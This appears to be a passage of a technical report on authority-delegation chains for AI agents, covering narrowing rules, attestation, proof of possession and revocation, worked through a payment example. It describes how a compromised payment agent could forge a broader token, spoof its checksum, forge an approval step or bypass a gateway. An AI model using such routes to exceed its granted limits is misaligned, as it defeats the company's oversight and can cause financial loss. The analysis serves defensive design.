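The parent hash identifies a child's parent, but it doesn't show that the parent's holder wrote the child. Anyone who sees the parent token can compute its SHA-256 digest, so they can write a new child with the correct parent hash, name their own public key in it and sign it with their own private key.

Niyikiza blocks this with two rules. The bank must verify the child's signature with the public key in the parent, so a stranger's signature fails. The child's issuer field must also contain the thumbprint of that key.

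Asor's text has no equivalent. The first of the eight steps requires the bank to verify every signature, using a trusted key for the root. No step specifies which key the bank should use for the other tokens. Only the sixth step uses a key named in a token, when the presenter proves possession of the key named in the last token.

The payment agent could use this gap to escape its own limits. It holds the root, because it has to present the whole chain to the bank. It could discard the other two tokens and write a replacement child that permits €5,000 to supplier C until 18:00, with its own key as both signer and holder. The eight steps would then go as follows:

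1. The root verifies under the trusted key, and the new child verifies under the payment agent's key.
2. The child's parent hash matches the root.
3. The chain has two tokens, fewer than the limit of three.
4. The child's authority lies within the root's.
5. Neither token has expired.
6. The payment agent proves that it holds the key named in the child.
7. The company hasn't revoked either token.
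8. The payment of €5,000 to C is within the child's limits.

The bank would pay, even though the invoice agent had limited the payment agent to €1,200 for A. An outsider who found the root in a log could do the same. The tokens would in effect become bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use.

In Asor's draft, a thief doesn't need the parent holder's key to make a new child, which undermines an important part of its defence. The draft acknowledges that a parent remains valid after an agent derives a child from it, and relies partly on the parent being useless without its holder's key. Niyikiza gave much the same answer when Madden raised the problem, explaining that parents stay valid on purpose so that an agent can derive several children and still make its own calls. That answer holds for Niyikiza's draft because of the two signer rules.

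An implementer may well close the gap without noticing it, because verifying a signature requires a key and the one named in the parent is the obvious choice. But a program that takes the key from the child's own header, or accepts a signature from any agent the company has registered, would also follow all eight steps. Asor's list of adversarial test cases includes widened limits, spliced parents, excessive depth and malformed text, but not a child signed with the wrong key. A company evaluating the library should add that case.

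To fix this, the bank should compute the thumbprint of the key that verifies each child and require it to match the thumbprint in the parent. SPKI had the same condition in 1999.

A delegating agent could also fill in any name for the user, so Niyikiza leaves the user's name out of the tokens. Asor builds on a standard token format that requires a "sub" field for the user, but the narrowing rules don't compare this field between parent and child tokens. The planning agent could therefore derive a child token that names the finance director instead of the clerk. A bank that needs to know whose authority it is acting on should read the name from the root token, which the company's server signed.

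Even with the right signer rule, a chain identifies keys rather than agents. If an attacker persuades the planning agent that a public key belongs to the invoice agent, the planning agent will name that key in a valid child directive. Niyikiza leaves it to each organisation to establish who controls which key.

### Deciding whether one limit lies within another

To accept a child directive, the bank has to establish that the parent also permits every call the child permits. It can't test every call, because even a single text argument has infinitely many possible values, so it needs a procedure that compares the limits themselves. The two limits in the example are easy to compare. A maximum of €2,000 lies within a maximum of €5,000, and the list "A, B" lies within "A, B, C".

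For new types of constraint, Niyikiza requires a comparison procedure with three properties. It must be *decidable*, meaning that it always finishes, and it may not depend on problems that are intractable in general. It must be *deterministic*, so that two programs always reach the same answer. And it must be *sound*: if it accepts child constraint *c* under parent constraint *p*, then for every value *v*,

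*c* permits *v* ⇒ *p* permits *v*.

A sound procedure may still reject a child that is in fact narrower, and Niyikiza's rules often do. The draft defines nine types of constraint, which makes 81 combinations of parent and child type. Only 19 can ever be valid, and the bank must refuse the rest. For instance, if a parent sets a range of up to €5,000, a child can fix the amount at exactly €1,200, but it can't list €1,000 and €1,200 as the two permitted amounts, because the rules don't allow a list under a range. The invoice agent would have to derive a separate token for each amount. This is inconvenient, but an honest agent can work around an unnecessary refusal, whereas a wrongly accepted child may cost the company money.

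Two programs can interpret **wildcards** differently. One might treat "payments.*" as covering "payments.create.urgent", while another limits it to names with one more part. They might also differ on whether it covers "payments" on its own. If the invoice agent's software and the bank's software use different rules, one accepts a chain that the other rejects. Asor settles this with a narrow grammar that allows an asterisk only at the end, after a dot. To test a child's operation, the bank removes the asterisk from the parent's and checks whether the child's begins with what is left. "payments.*" therefore covers "payments.create", "payments.create.urgent" and the narrower wildcard "payments.create.*", but neither "payments" nor "paymentsx.create". The grammar doesn't allow "*", "payments.cr*" or "payments.*.read".

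A third draft with a similar chain, Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026), avoids the question by comparing operations byte for byte. Hassan excludes wildcards on the grounds that narrowing couldn't be verified if only some programs applied the matching rule. Similarly, where a condition requires a minimum duration, the draft accepts days and years but rejects months, because a month has no fixed length and a program couldn't always tell whether it was longer than 30 days.

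Exact names also prevent a root from permitting operations added after it was approved. If the bank introduces "payments.refund" next month, a long-lived root with "payments.*" will permit it. The drawback of exact names is that the company must issue a new root whenever an agent needs an operation that the old one doesn't list.

**Regular expressions**, which describe patterns of text, are harder. Suppose the root allows invoice numbers that match `INV-2026-[0-9]+` and the child allows `INV-2026-10[0-9][0-9]`. A program can check that the child's pattern is narrower by converting both patterns into state machines and searching for a number that the child accepts and the root refuses. But these machines can become very large. The short pattern `[0-9]*9[0-9]{19}`, which matches numbers whose twentieth digit from the end is a 9, needs a deterministic machine with more than a million states.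 An attacker could put such patterns into a token to exhaust the bank's computer. Many software libraries also support back-references, which let a pattern require an earlier piece of the text to appear again. With back-references, no program can decide in every case whether one pattern is narrower than another.

Neither draft includes regular expressions among its standard constraints. A company could add them to Niyikiza's format with a simple rule that a child must either repeat its parent's pattern exactly or name one value that matches it. The bank could check both cases quickly, but it would refuse the narrower invoice pattern above.

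Asor includes prefixes, which are simple to compare but easy to misuse. A child that may read files beginning with "/invoices/2026/10" is narrower than a parent that allows "/invoices/2026". However, the parent's prefix also matches "/invoices/2026-private/salaries" and "/invoices/2026/../payroll", the second of which many systems interpret as "/invoices/payroll". Niyikiza sketches a path constraint that avoids both problems by resolving ".." first and then comparing whole folder names.

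Asor also leaves more of the comparison to the implementer. The draft requires the child's permitted values to be a subset of the parent's and gives examples for maximums, minimums, lists and ranges. It doesn't specify what a program should do when parent and child use different types of constraint, such as a prefix in the parent and a list in the child. Two programs could therefore both follow the draft and still disagree about whether a chain is valid.

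Checking that each directive is no broader than the one before is harder when a token can contain a program. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme in which a server signs a record of each delegation, and the record may include a policy in Rego, a general-purpose policy language. The March version requires each policy to be at least as restrictive as the one before, but gives no procedure for checking this. No procedure could work for every policy in a language with unrestricted whole-number arithmetic. Such a policy could permit a call only if its arguments solve a certain equation, and no program can determine for every equation whether a whole-number solution exists.

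In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' example, the second agent in the chain receives permission for the action "cart_op" from the first and passes on permission for "inventory_check" to a third. This breaks the draft's own rule because the second policy, read as Rego, permits something that the first refuses. A person might still regard checking stock as part of managing a shopping cart.

### Testing the action against every token

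The bank can avoid comparing constraints by testing the payment against every token in the chain and paying only if all of them permit it. A child token with a limit of €20,000 then does no harm, because its parent's €2,000 limit still applies. Macaroons work like this, and SPKI's reduction rule produces the same result by intersecting the permissions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along its chain. Tallam argues for the design's invariants without formally proving them, but reports that the narrowing worked correctly in every trial of a reference implementation.

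With this method, the bank only has to evaluate each constraint for one payment. Even a complicated regular expression is acceptable if the bank can match it against one invoice number in reasonable time. However, nobody can tell an agent's actual authority from its last token alone. The payment agent might hold a token for €20,000 and discover the real limit only when the bank refuses the order. Comparing the tokens instead lets any agent reject a child token that claims more authority than its parent as soon as it receives one.

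After checking that each child token is narrower than its parent, a careful bank can also test the order against all three tokens instead of just the last. The extra tests take very little time, and they would catch an excessive payment that a bug in the comparison code had let through.

### How fast the chain grows

Each hop adds a complete token, and the bank needs all of them. In Niyikiza's format, the child in the example has about 560 bytes of content if the root lists only "payments.create". Encoding it as web-safe text increases this to about 750, and the header and Ed25519 signature bring the token to roughly 860 bytes. The root is smaller, at about 710, because it has no parent hash and a shorter issuer name. After *n* derivations, the chain takes up approximately

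710 + 860*n* bytes,

or about 2,400 bytes for the three tokens. The proof of possession adds another 350. Only about 270 of each child's 860 bytes describe what the agent may do. The rest is mostly identifiers, the key, the hash and the signature. Biscuit is much more compact, with 136 bytes for an added restriction in its library's example.

The growth is linear because the tokens travel side by side. If each child token contained its parent, every hop would encode the older tokens again, making them a third longer.

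Real tokens are likely to be larger than these, since they permit more operations and contain full account numbers. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 KB per token, or 3 to 12 KB for a chain of three. Many web servers and proxies refuse headers above 4 to 8 KB, so the draft recommends sending the chain in the request body. It also recommends that programs reject any token above 64 KB and any chain above 256 KB, to stop an attacker from exhausting their memory.

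Signatures that resist quantum computers would make the chain much longer. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 3,227 characters as text, compared with 86 for Ed25519. In Niyikiza's format, the token also contains the next agent's public key. That key is 1,750 characters long, and the token's own encoding lengthens it by a third. Each hop would add about 6,300 bytes, so two tokens would exceed Apache's default header limit.

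A long chain also reveals more. The payment agent only needs to know that it may pay A up to €1,200, but the tokens it must present also show that B and C are suppliers and that the company was prepared to pay €5,000 at a time. Niyikiza acknowledges that chains can expose how an organisation delegates work, but the draft doesn't cover encrypting the tokens. Neither format includes selective disclosure, which the payment schemes use to hide such fields.

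### What the formal verification covers

Niyikiza regards I4 as the novel part of the design because the other invariants rely on well-established cryptography and checks. The draft describes formal verification of the narrowing rules as "in progress" and lists three methods.

The first is bounded model checking with Alloy, a tool that searches exhaustively for counterexamples up to a chosen size. Niyikiza applies it to constraints that are sets, such as lists of payees, and reports no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values. A mistake in such simple rules would probably show up in a small case, but the search can't rule out one that appears only with more constraints or values.

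The second method uses Z3, a program that can prove statements about all numbers, for numeric and structural constraints. For example, it could prove that a range rule is sound for every pair of limits. The June draft reports no results from this method. The third method, property-based testing, runs Tenuo's Rust code on many generated inputs and checks that the expected properties hold. It can find bugs but can't prove that none remain.

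All this work concerns I4. The draft claims no formal proof of the complete protocol, which includes signatures, parent hashes and proof of possession. The results so far come from the format's author, and Niyikiza encourages others to publish independent analyses. The draft also requires anyone who writes a separate implementation to test it on all combinations of constraint types, including those the bank must reject.

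Asor claims no formal verification. The draft argues that a child directive can't exceed its parent because the deriving agent computes it as the overlap between the parent's authority and the requested authority. But a compromised agent can skip this computation and sign a broader directive, so the protection again depends on the bank's comparison. Asor does supply test chains, some that every program must accept and others that every program must reject, which independent developers can use to check whether their programs agree.

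## Attesting the software that handles a directive

Every check on a chain of directives ultimately relies on a key. If an attacker replaces the invoice agent's program on its server but leaves the private key in place, the new program can sign a directive to pay B €2,000. The bank will accept it because the signature is valid and the amount is within the parent's limit. Attestation adds signed evidence about the software that held the key and the platform it ran on.

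### From evidence to attestation result

The vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (January 2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. Unlike the individual drafts on agent delegation, it has IETF consensus, but it is informational and defines roles rather than message formats.

| Role | Task | In the payment chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the invoice agent |
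| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the server's processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The maker of the invoice agent |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and signs a result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Applies its own policy to the result | The bank's gateway |

A measurement is usually a hash of a program that another component computes just before the program starts. Birkholz and colleagues want the measuring component isolated from the program it measures. Otherwise, a replaced invoice agent could report the hash of the original. On many computers, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure the agent. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's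 assurance about it.

The verifier checks the signature on the evidence, compares the measurements with the reference values and signs its conclusion, the *attestation result*. The gateway therefore needs only the verifier's public key and doesn't have to interpret every processor maker's reports.

The *Entity Attestation Token* (RFC 9711, 2025) provides a format for both documents. It is a JWT or its binary equivalent, with standard fields for such things as measurements and whether debugging is switched off. For the invoice agent, the two documents might contain the following:

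| | Evidence | Attestation result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The processor's attestation key | The verifier |
| Software | Hashes of the firmware, kernel and agent | "Matches invoice agent 4.2" |
| Debugging | Off | Off |
| Signing key | Hash of the agent's public key | The same hash |
| Freshness | The verifier's nonce | Valid from 15:10 to 15:40 |

### Fresh evidence from the right key holder

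A *nonce* is an unpredictable number that the verifier generates for one request and expects to find in the signed evidence. Without it, an attacker could record the invoice agent's evidence on Monday, replace the program on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues also describe signed timestamps, but these need a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. A third option is an identifier that a central service sends to all parties at intervals.

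The nonce shows that the server signed the evidence recently, but the measurements may be older. A server that started on Monday can answer Friday's nonce with Monday's hashes. If an attacker rewrites the agent's memory on Wednesday, those hashes don't change.

Fresh evidence must also identify the key that signs the directives. Otherwise, an attacker could keep an unaltered invoice agent on a second server, and the altered agent could forward the verifier's nonce to that server and present the resulting evidence as its own. AMD's and Intel's attestation reports for protected virtual machines have a 64-byte field that the software inside can set. The agent generates a key pair when it starts and writes a hash of the nonce and its public key into the field, and the processor signs the whole report. Evidence from the second server is then tied to that server's key, so it can't authenticate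 the altered agent's signatures.

The processor doesn't interpret those 64 bytes. The link holds only if the measured program generated the key itself and never reveals the private half, so whoever approves the program has to check both conditions.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses the reverse order for cloud servers, where a key service releases the keys only after the environment's measurements match the expected values. The design, which has no full implementation yet, also grades how well keys are protected. Level 0 is a key in ordinary software, level 1 is a keystore without hardware isolation, and level 2 is a key in dedicated secure hardware. At level 3, the key sits in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area that also isolates the agent's code, and the evidence includes measurements of the software that runs the agent.

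The step from level 2 to level 3 should matter to a bank. Dedicated hardware stops a thief from copying the key, but malware on the same machine may still be able to request signatures. Ganesan has the key-holding program refuse any process that it didn't launch, and concedes that this check is weaker on platforms that can't reliably determine which program launched a process.

### The invoice agent at the bank's gateway

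Suppose the invoice agent runs in a protected virtual machine at a cloud provider, and the planning agent is about to derive a directive for it.

1. The virtual machine starts. The platform measures its contents, including the agent's program, prompt and tools, and the agent generates a key pair.
2. The agent asks the verifier for a nonce and obtains signed evidence that contains the measurements, the nonce and its public key.
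3. The verifier appraises the evidence and returns a result that is valid for 30 minutes.
4. The planning agent checks the result and names the invoice agent's key in the directive it derives.
5. The invoice agent signs a narrower directive for the payment agent and attaches the result.
6. The payment agent sends the payment order to the gateway with the chain of directives and the result.
7. The gateway checks the chain and the order as before. It also checks the verifier's signature on the result, the expiry time, and whether the key in the result is the one that signed the last directive. Finally, it applies its own policy, which might require level 3 for payments above €1,000.

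The gateway still needs the chain alongside the attestation, because only the chain connects the key to the clerk's company. The attestation connects the key to the software, and anybody can rent a protected virtual machine and run the same commercial invoice agent in it with matching measurements. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about company networks, where an employer wants to admit its own healthy laptops but not every healthy laptop of the same make.

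This result covers only the invoice agent. A compromised payment agent could still misuse whatever authority it receives, so the gateway needs a result for that agent too. Ganesan requires attestation for the key at every hop and forbids a delegating agent from lowering the minimum level.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the *passport model*, because the agent obtains a document once and shows it to whoever asks. In their *background-check model*, the agent gives its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The gateway can choose the nonce itself and get an appraisal of evidence signed seconds earlier. But an outage at the verifier stops payments immediately, whereas in the passport model agents can keep working until their results expire.

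### Genuine platform, expected code, right output

A company that describes its agent as "attested" could mean any of three things.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The platform is genuine | A signature from a key that the manufacturer vouches for | Somebody may have extracted the key |
| The expected code is loaded | Measurements that match the reference values | The code may have flaws, or an attacker may have changed it in memory |
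| The output is right | Nothing in the attestation | B's invoice may not be for the amount in the directive |

The first claim became weaker in October 2025, when the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server could tap its memory with equipment costing under $1,000, extract Intel attestation keys and forge evidence. The bank therefore has to consider who has physical access to the server as well as who made the processor. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested that a verifier might trust only particular devices on secure premises. Ganesan leaves physical attacks out of the threat model.

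The second claim covers only what the platform measures. If the invoice agent calls a language model over the internet, the measurements cover the program that makes the call but not the model or any relay in between.

Attestation can't establish the third claim, because the output depends on the input as well as the program. An invoice agent with the approved code, prompt and key can read a misleading line in B's invoice and write €2,300 instead of €1,450. The measurements don't include the invoice, so the attestation result is the same as for a correct payment. A bug in the approved code that produced the wrong amount would also leave the result unchanged.

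### Agentic JWT

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) tries to establish the second claim without special hardware. It starts from the problem that several agents in one application often share a single OAuth identity, so a server can't tell which of them is calling. The paper appeared in September 2025, followed by the Internet-Draft *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) on 31 December and version 01 of the draft (Goswami, 2026) on 27 June. It is an individual draft, and Goswami has a US patent application pending on the system.

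Each agent gets an identity based on its configuration. A library inside the application, the *shim*, collects the agent's identifier, its prompt template, its tools and settings such as the model's name. It writes these as JSON and hashes the JSON with SHA-256 to produce the *agent checksum*. By default, the checksum covers each tool's name, description and parameters. Developers can also include a tool's source code, with comments and formatting removed. The table shows what the checksum would detect in the payment agent.

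| Change | Default checksum | Checksum with tool code |
|---|---|---|
| A new line in the prompt says to pay supplier D | Changes | Changes |
| The agent gains a tool for editing supplier records | Changes | Changes |
| The payment tool's code redirects the money | Stays the same | Changes |
| A library that the payment tool calls redirects the money | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The provider puts a different model behind the same name | Stays the same | Stays the same |

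The June draft requires the canonical JSON of RFC 8785, but its sample code uses Python's ordinary JSON function and gives some fields different names. A developer who follows the text will therefore get a different checksum for the same agent than one who copies the code.

Before an agent can work, the company sends its full description and public key to the authorization server, which computes the checksum itself and stores it. The company can also register a workflow. For the clerk's request, this might have three steps: list the invoices, obtain the clerk's approval, and pay. When the payment agent reaches the last step, the shim computes the checksum again and sends it to the server with the agent's identifier, the current step, the agents that acted earlier and the steps already completed. The server then checks that:

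- the request uses the new "agent_checksum" grant type
- the agent is in the registry
- the checksum equals the latest one on record
- the agent may perform this step, and the required earlier steps are complete.

If everything matches, the server signs an *intent token*, normally valid for five minutes. The token identifies the agent, workflow and step, and includes the agent's checksum and public key, along with hashes of the earlier agents and steps. The workflow check is off unless the request turns it on. Proof of possession is also optional for the bank.

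The token ties the payment agent to the step "pay", but not to €1,450. The example token in Goswami's paper has a field for the circumstances of the task, such as which version of a program to work on. That field could have held B's invoice number and amount, but the June draft's list of claims omits it. The company would still need a constraint envelope or a chain of directives to protect the amount.

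A more serious problem is that the server computes the checksum only at registration. For each token request, it compares the stored checksum with a value that the client sends. Every intent token contains the checksum, so it isn't secret, and a modified payment agent can send the original value. Goswami relies on the shim to prevent this. The paper describes the shim as tamper-proof and has it send a checksum of its own code, but a modified shim can also send the original's checksum. Isolating the measuring component from the program it measures is supposed to prevent this kind of self-reporting.

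The list of completed steps has the same weakness. Under the June draft's procedure, the server looks for the approval step in the list the client sent, so a compromised payment agent could add the clerk's approval itself. The draft's table of safeguards mentions an authorization server that tracks the workflow. A company should insist on that version and require the approval to come from the approval service, not the agent.

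Hardware could close the gap in the checksum if the platform measured the shim and signed the result. The paper only names an optional profile for trusted execution environments, without specifying what the hardware would measure or who would appraise the evidence.

### What the prototype's blocking rate supports

Goswami built a prototype in Python that repairs vulnerable software packages. A supervisor agent directs three others: a planner that reads the list of packages and looks up known flaws, a classifier that identifies the type of software, and a patcher that can write to the code repository. GitHub and the vulnerability database don't support intent tokens, so a proxy checks the tokens instead.

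Goswami used Microsoft's STRIDE method to draw up the twelve threats in the test. An attacker might impersonate an agent, replay a token, replace the shim, change an agent while it runs, inject a prompt or tamper with a workflow. The other six threats are misusing a more privileged agent, skipping a step, requesting too wide a scope, disguising where a request came from, manipulating the delegation chain and exposing an agent's configuration. Together, the threats cover every STRIDE category except denial of service. Goswami ran each scenario first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with intent tokens, and reports that the prototype blocked all the threat requests.

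The paper leaves the results for individual threats and the number of attempts to a later journal article. If Goswami tried each threat once, the evidence is weak, because a system that lets through 22% of such attacks would still stop all twelve about one time in 20. This calculation also assumes that the twelve threats are a fair sample of what attackers would do, but Goswami chose them and designed a safeguard for each. A server that refused every request would also block all twelve, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate requests the prototype refused.

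For some threats, "blocked" could mean several things. The result for a replaced shim would be the most informative, but its meaning depends on whether the replacement sent its own checksum or copied the original's, which the paper doesn't say. For prompt injection, Goswami acknowledges that the system has trouble distinguishing an attack from the ordinary text an application inserts into a prompt template, and that its method still needs testing in a range of real situations. The December draft is more cautious than the 100% figure, since it excludes "LLM safety" from the protocol's scope.

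I read the figure as a functional test. It suggests the prototype refuses requests with the wrong checksum, workflow step or key when the shim reports accurately. It doesn't measure how often the prototype would stop an attacker who knows the design and controls the client.

The overhead appears small, but the figures are hard to compare. The paper's abstract puts it at less than one millisecond, while its list of contributions puts it at less than two. In the June draft, Goswami reports an overhead of about 4.3% over issuing a standard OAuth token. That would equal two milliseconds if a standard token took 47 milliseconds to issue, but neither document gives that time.

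### Updates and who approves a measurement

A hash shows that a program has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the invoice agent's prompt invalidates its old measurement just as replacing the agent with malware would. Prompts and tools may change every week, and each time somebody has to approve the new measurement before the agent can work again.

Gradual updates are particularly awkward in Agentic JWT because the server compares checksums only with the latest registration. If the company runs ten copies of the invoice agent and has updated five, the other five can't get tokens. A verifier like the one Birkholz and colleagues describe can accept a set of values, so both versions can run during the changeover. The company then has to remove the old value promptly, or an attacker could reinstall the earlier version and exploit a flaw the update fixed.

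An update can also make existing directives unusable. If the invoice agent generates a new key every time it starts, the updated version can't use a directive that names the old key, even if that directive doesn't expire until 17:00. The planning agent then has to derive another one.

Several parties share the decision about which measurements to accept. The maker of the invoice agent publishes the hash of each release, the verifier's owner decides which releases pass, and the bank decides which results are good enough for a payment. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a working-group draft on the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page, provides a common format for delivering reference values to verifiers. The format doesn't help the bank judge whether a prompt or program is safe. If the clerk's company runs the verifier, a positive result shows only that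 the company approved its own software. For stronger assurance, the bank can run the verifier itself or require an outside auditor to approve each release.

Attackers could also target the approval process. In both the paper and the June draft, Goswami suggests that the system that builds and installs new versions should also register them automatically. An attacker who breaks into that system could register an altered payment agent as the next official release. The altered agent's checksum would then match, and the authorization server would issue it genuine intent tokens.

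## Checking a directive at the point of execution

An altered payment agent with genuine tokens can't move money until the bank accepts its order. The bank is the *enforcement point*, the component that checks a directive immediately before the action and permits or refuses it. Verifying the signatures, parent hashes, depth and narrowing of the whole chain doesn't establish whether the directive is still current, whether the right party is presenting it, or whether this payment fits within the clerk's limits.

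### Where to put the checks

Of the three arrangements Jiang and colleagues compare, checking only at the endpoint is the simplest, but if the planning agent misreads "this week" at 15:12, nobody finds out until the orders reach the bank. It also works only if the original binding reaches the bank intact. Checking at every hop catches mistakes sooner, but a compromised hop won't report its own tampering, and every agent has to see and understand the clerk's limits.

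Jiang and colleagues' system binds each fact at the earliest point where a program can verify it, carries the binding to the end of the chain, and checks it again wherever the directive enters another organisation's systems. The endpoint makes the final decision. The earlier checks are only extra protection, because an attacker may control the hops that perform them.

The endpoint also has to check because there may be more than one way to reach it. Suppose the clerk's company routes all its agents' tool calls through a gateway that checks directives. Behind the gateway, a payment server that sends orders to the bank has its own address on the internal network. A compromised invoice agent with that address can send an order straight to the server, bypassing the gateway that would have refused it. Requirement R5, non-bypass enforcement, covers this case. To meet it, the payment server must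 verify the directive itself, even if the gateway has already done so. A firewall rule that blocks direct calls would also help, but a single mistake in the rule would reopen the path.

If the bank doesn't understand directives and accepts any order sent with the company's password, the last effective check is where the company keeps that password, because an agent that holds it can bypass all the other checks. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes keeping such credentials on a *delegation server* that agents can't read. An agent sends the server its token and a requested operation. The server checks both, makes the call with the stored credential and returns only the response. The proposal is version 00 of an individual Internet-Draft, dated 28 July.

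### The checks that remain

Once the chain itself has verified, the bank still has five things to check.

| Check | What the bank compares | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The expiry of every directive with its own clock | An order arrives at 16:31 under a directive that expired at 16:30 |
| Possession | A fresh signature with the key named in the last directive | A thief has copied the directive but not the key |
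| Replay | The proof and payment numbers with its records | The same order arrives twice |
| Revocation | Each directive with a list of withdrawn ones | The company withdrew the directive at 15:12 |
| Action | The order with every limit, and the total so far | The order exceeds €1,200 |

Asor checks possession and then the action, while Niyikiza checks the action's arguments first. The order doesn't affect which payments go through, because failing any check leads to a refusal. However, Niyikiza requires the bank to verify each token's signature before fully parsing its contents, so that an attacker can't crash the parser with a malformed forgery.

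Clocks on different computers rarely agree exactly, so Niyikiza recommends accepting tokens with an issue time up to 30 seconds in the future, but allows no tolerance for expired ones. The bank should also check the time again if an order waits before going out. Otherwise, an order that passes the check at 16:29 and sits in a queue until 16:40 would go out after its directive had expired.

### DPoP and mutual TLS

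Directives are easy to copy because, as Niyikiza points out, tokens pass through language models' context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can read them. With *proof of possession*, a copied token is useless without the private key that matches the public key inside it.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449, September 2023) defines a standard way for a web client to prove that it holds the key tied to its access token. With each request, the client sends the access token and a signed JWT that contains a unique identifier, the time, the HTTP method and the web address. The server verifies the signature and checks that the signing key matches the one tied to the access token.

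With mutual TLS, the client proves possession of its private key once per connection instead of once per request. During the handshake, it presents a certificate, which ordinary TLS requires only of the server, and proves that it holds the matching key. The access token contains a hash of the client's certificate, so the bank can refuse a token that arrives over somebody else's connection. However, the proof covers only that connection. If a load balancer at the edge of the bank's network decrypts the traffic, the payment system behind it has to trust the load balancer's report of which certificate the client used. Asor permits mutual TLS only where the operators control the whole path.

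### A proof that omits the arguments

Suppose the payment agent has a directive for payments of up to €1,200 to A and orders a payment of €300. The order passes through a proxy that decrypts requests and forwards them to the bank. The DPoP proof covers the method, "POST", and the address, "https://bank.example/payments", but not the amount. A compromised proxy can therefore change €300 to €1,200 and forward the same proof. The signature, method and address are still correct, and the new amount is within the directive's limit, so the bank pays €1,200.

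Niyikiza's proof also covers the operation and all its arguments. For the €300 payment, it would look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "proof-8841",
  "iat": 1791555000,
  "aat_id": "<identifier of the payment agent's directive>",
  "aat_tool": "payments.create",
  "aat_aud": "https://bank.example",
  "hta": { "amount_cents": 30000, "payee": "A" }
}
```

The bank writes the arguments it received as canonical JSON and compares them with the signed ones in "hta". If the proxy has changed 30000 to 120000, they don't match.

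| Method | What the key holder signs | Can a proxy that decrypts the order change the amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The handshake for one connection | Yes, if the bank trusts it to receive the connection |
| DPoP | The method, address, time and an identifier | Yes |
| Niyikiza's proof | The operation, arguments, directive, time and an identifier | No |

Asor's format has this gap because it relies on DPoP. The draft requires a proof "bound to this request", but DPoP binds the proof only to the request's method and address. A company that uses Asor's format should also sign the body of the order, for example with HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421).

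The gap is wider in Sweeney's protocol, which binds the proof to the request's method and address. Agents send every operation to the same "/exercise" address and specify what they want in the request. Sweeney argues that the binding prevents the proof's reuse for another operation, but a proof for reading an invoice would cover the same method and address as one for paying it. The server also checks a nonce, which can stop the proof from being used twice but can't stop the first request from being changed in transit.

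Even when a proof covers every argument, the bank must still execute exactly the values it compared and interpret them correctly. If "A" refers to an entry in a list of payees, someone who edits that entry can redirect the money without changing the signed arguments. Niyikiza leaves this to the tool that carries out the action.

### Replays and honest retries

A thief can copy a possession proof as well as a directive. Niyikiza recommends that the bank accept a proof only if its timestamp is within 30 seconds of the bank's clock. A copied proof then works for 30 seconds if the clocks agree, or for a minute if the agent's clock runs 30 seconds fast. A program can send a payment order many times in that time. Niyikiza therefore considers a time limit sufficient only for operations that are harmless to repeat, such as reading a file. For anything irreversible, the bank must also remember the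 identifiers of the proofs it has accepted.

This record can be small because the bank can delete an identifier once the proof is too old to pass the time check. At 1,000 orders a second, the record would contain at most about 60,000 identifiers. If the bank runs several copies of its payment system, they must share the record, or the thief can send the same proof to each copy. Naming the recipient in the proof, as "aat_aud" does above, prevents the thief from using the proof at a different bank.

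Remembering proofs doesn't stop the payment agent from paying B twice, because the agent can sign a new proof for each order. This can happen without an attack. Suppose the agent sends B's order and the bank pays it, but the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent has no confirmation of the payment, so it tries again. It signs a new proof because the bank would reject the old one as a replay, and the bank pays B a second time.

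The bank needs a payment number that stays the same when the agent retries. If the number arrives a second time, the bank returns the first result instead of paying again. The number should come from the invoice or the directive, since a compromised agent could otherwise invent a new one. The bank has to keep each number at least until the directive expires, which may take hours.

### Why the parent directive stays valid

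When the invoice agent derives a €1,200 directive for the payment agent, its own €2,000 directive remains valid. The invoice agent derives the new directive on its own machine without telling the bank, and the bank verifies chains without contacting anyone, so the bank can't know the new directive exists until it receives it. The lower limit therefore restricts only the payment agent. The invoice agent, or anyone who steals its key, can still order a payment of €2,000.

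Proof of possession doesn't help if the invoice agent is compromised or its key is stolen. In either case, only expiry or revocation ends the parent's authority.

### How long a revoked directive keeps working

Asor revokes tokens using *status lists*, a format defined in *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026). The IETF's tracker shows version 21 of this working-group document in the RFC Editor's queue. A status list is a long row of bits. The issuer assigns each token a position in the row and can revoke the token later by changing the bit there. A status service signs the list, and the bank downloads a copy.

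One list can cover millions of tokens, so the bank doesn't have to ask the issuer about each payment, and the issuer doesn't learn which tokens the bank is checking.

The scheme is awkward for directives that agents derive offline. Asor lets each token refer to a status list but doesn't explain how an agent gets a position on that list for a new child token. Unless the company reserves positions for its agents in advance, it may be able to revoke only the root token. Asor allows the bank to treat all descendants of a revoked token as revoked, so revoking the root would stop a compromised payment agent, but it would also stop every other agent working on the clerk's request.

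The bank's copy of the list also goes out of date. The format's "ttl" field sets how long the bank may cache a copy. After that, according to the wording in a review on the IETF tracker, the bank "SHOULD" fetch a fresh one, which is weaker than a requirement.

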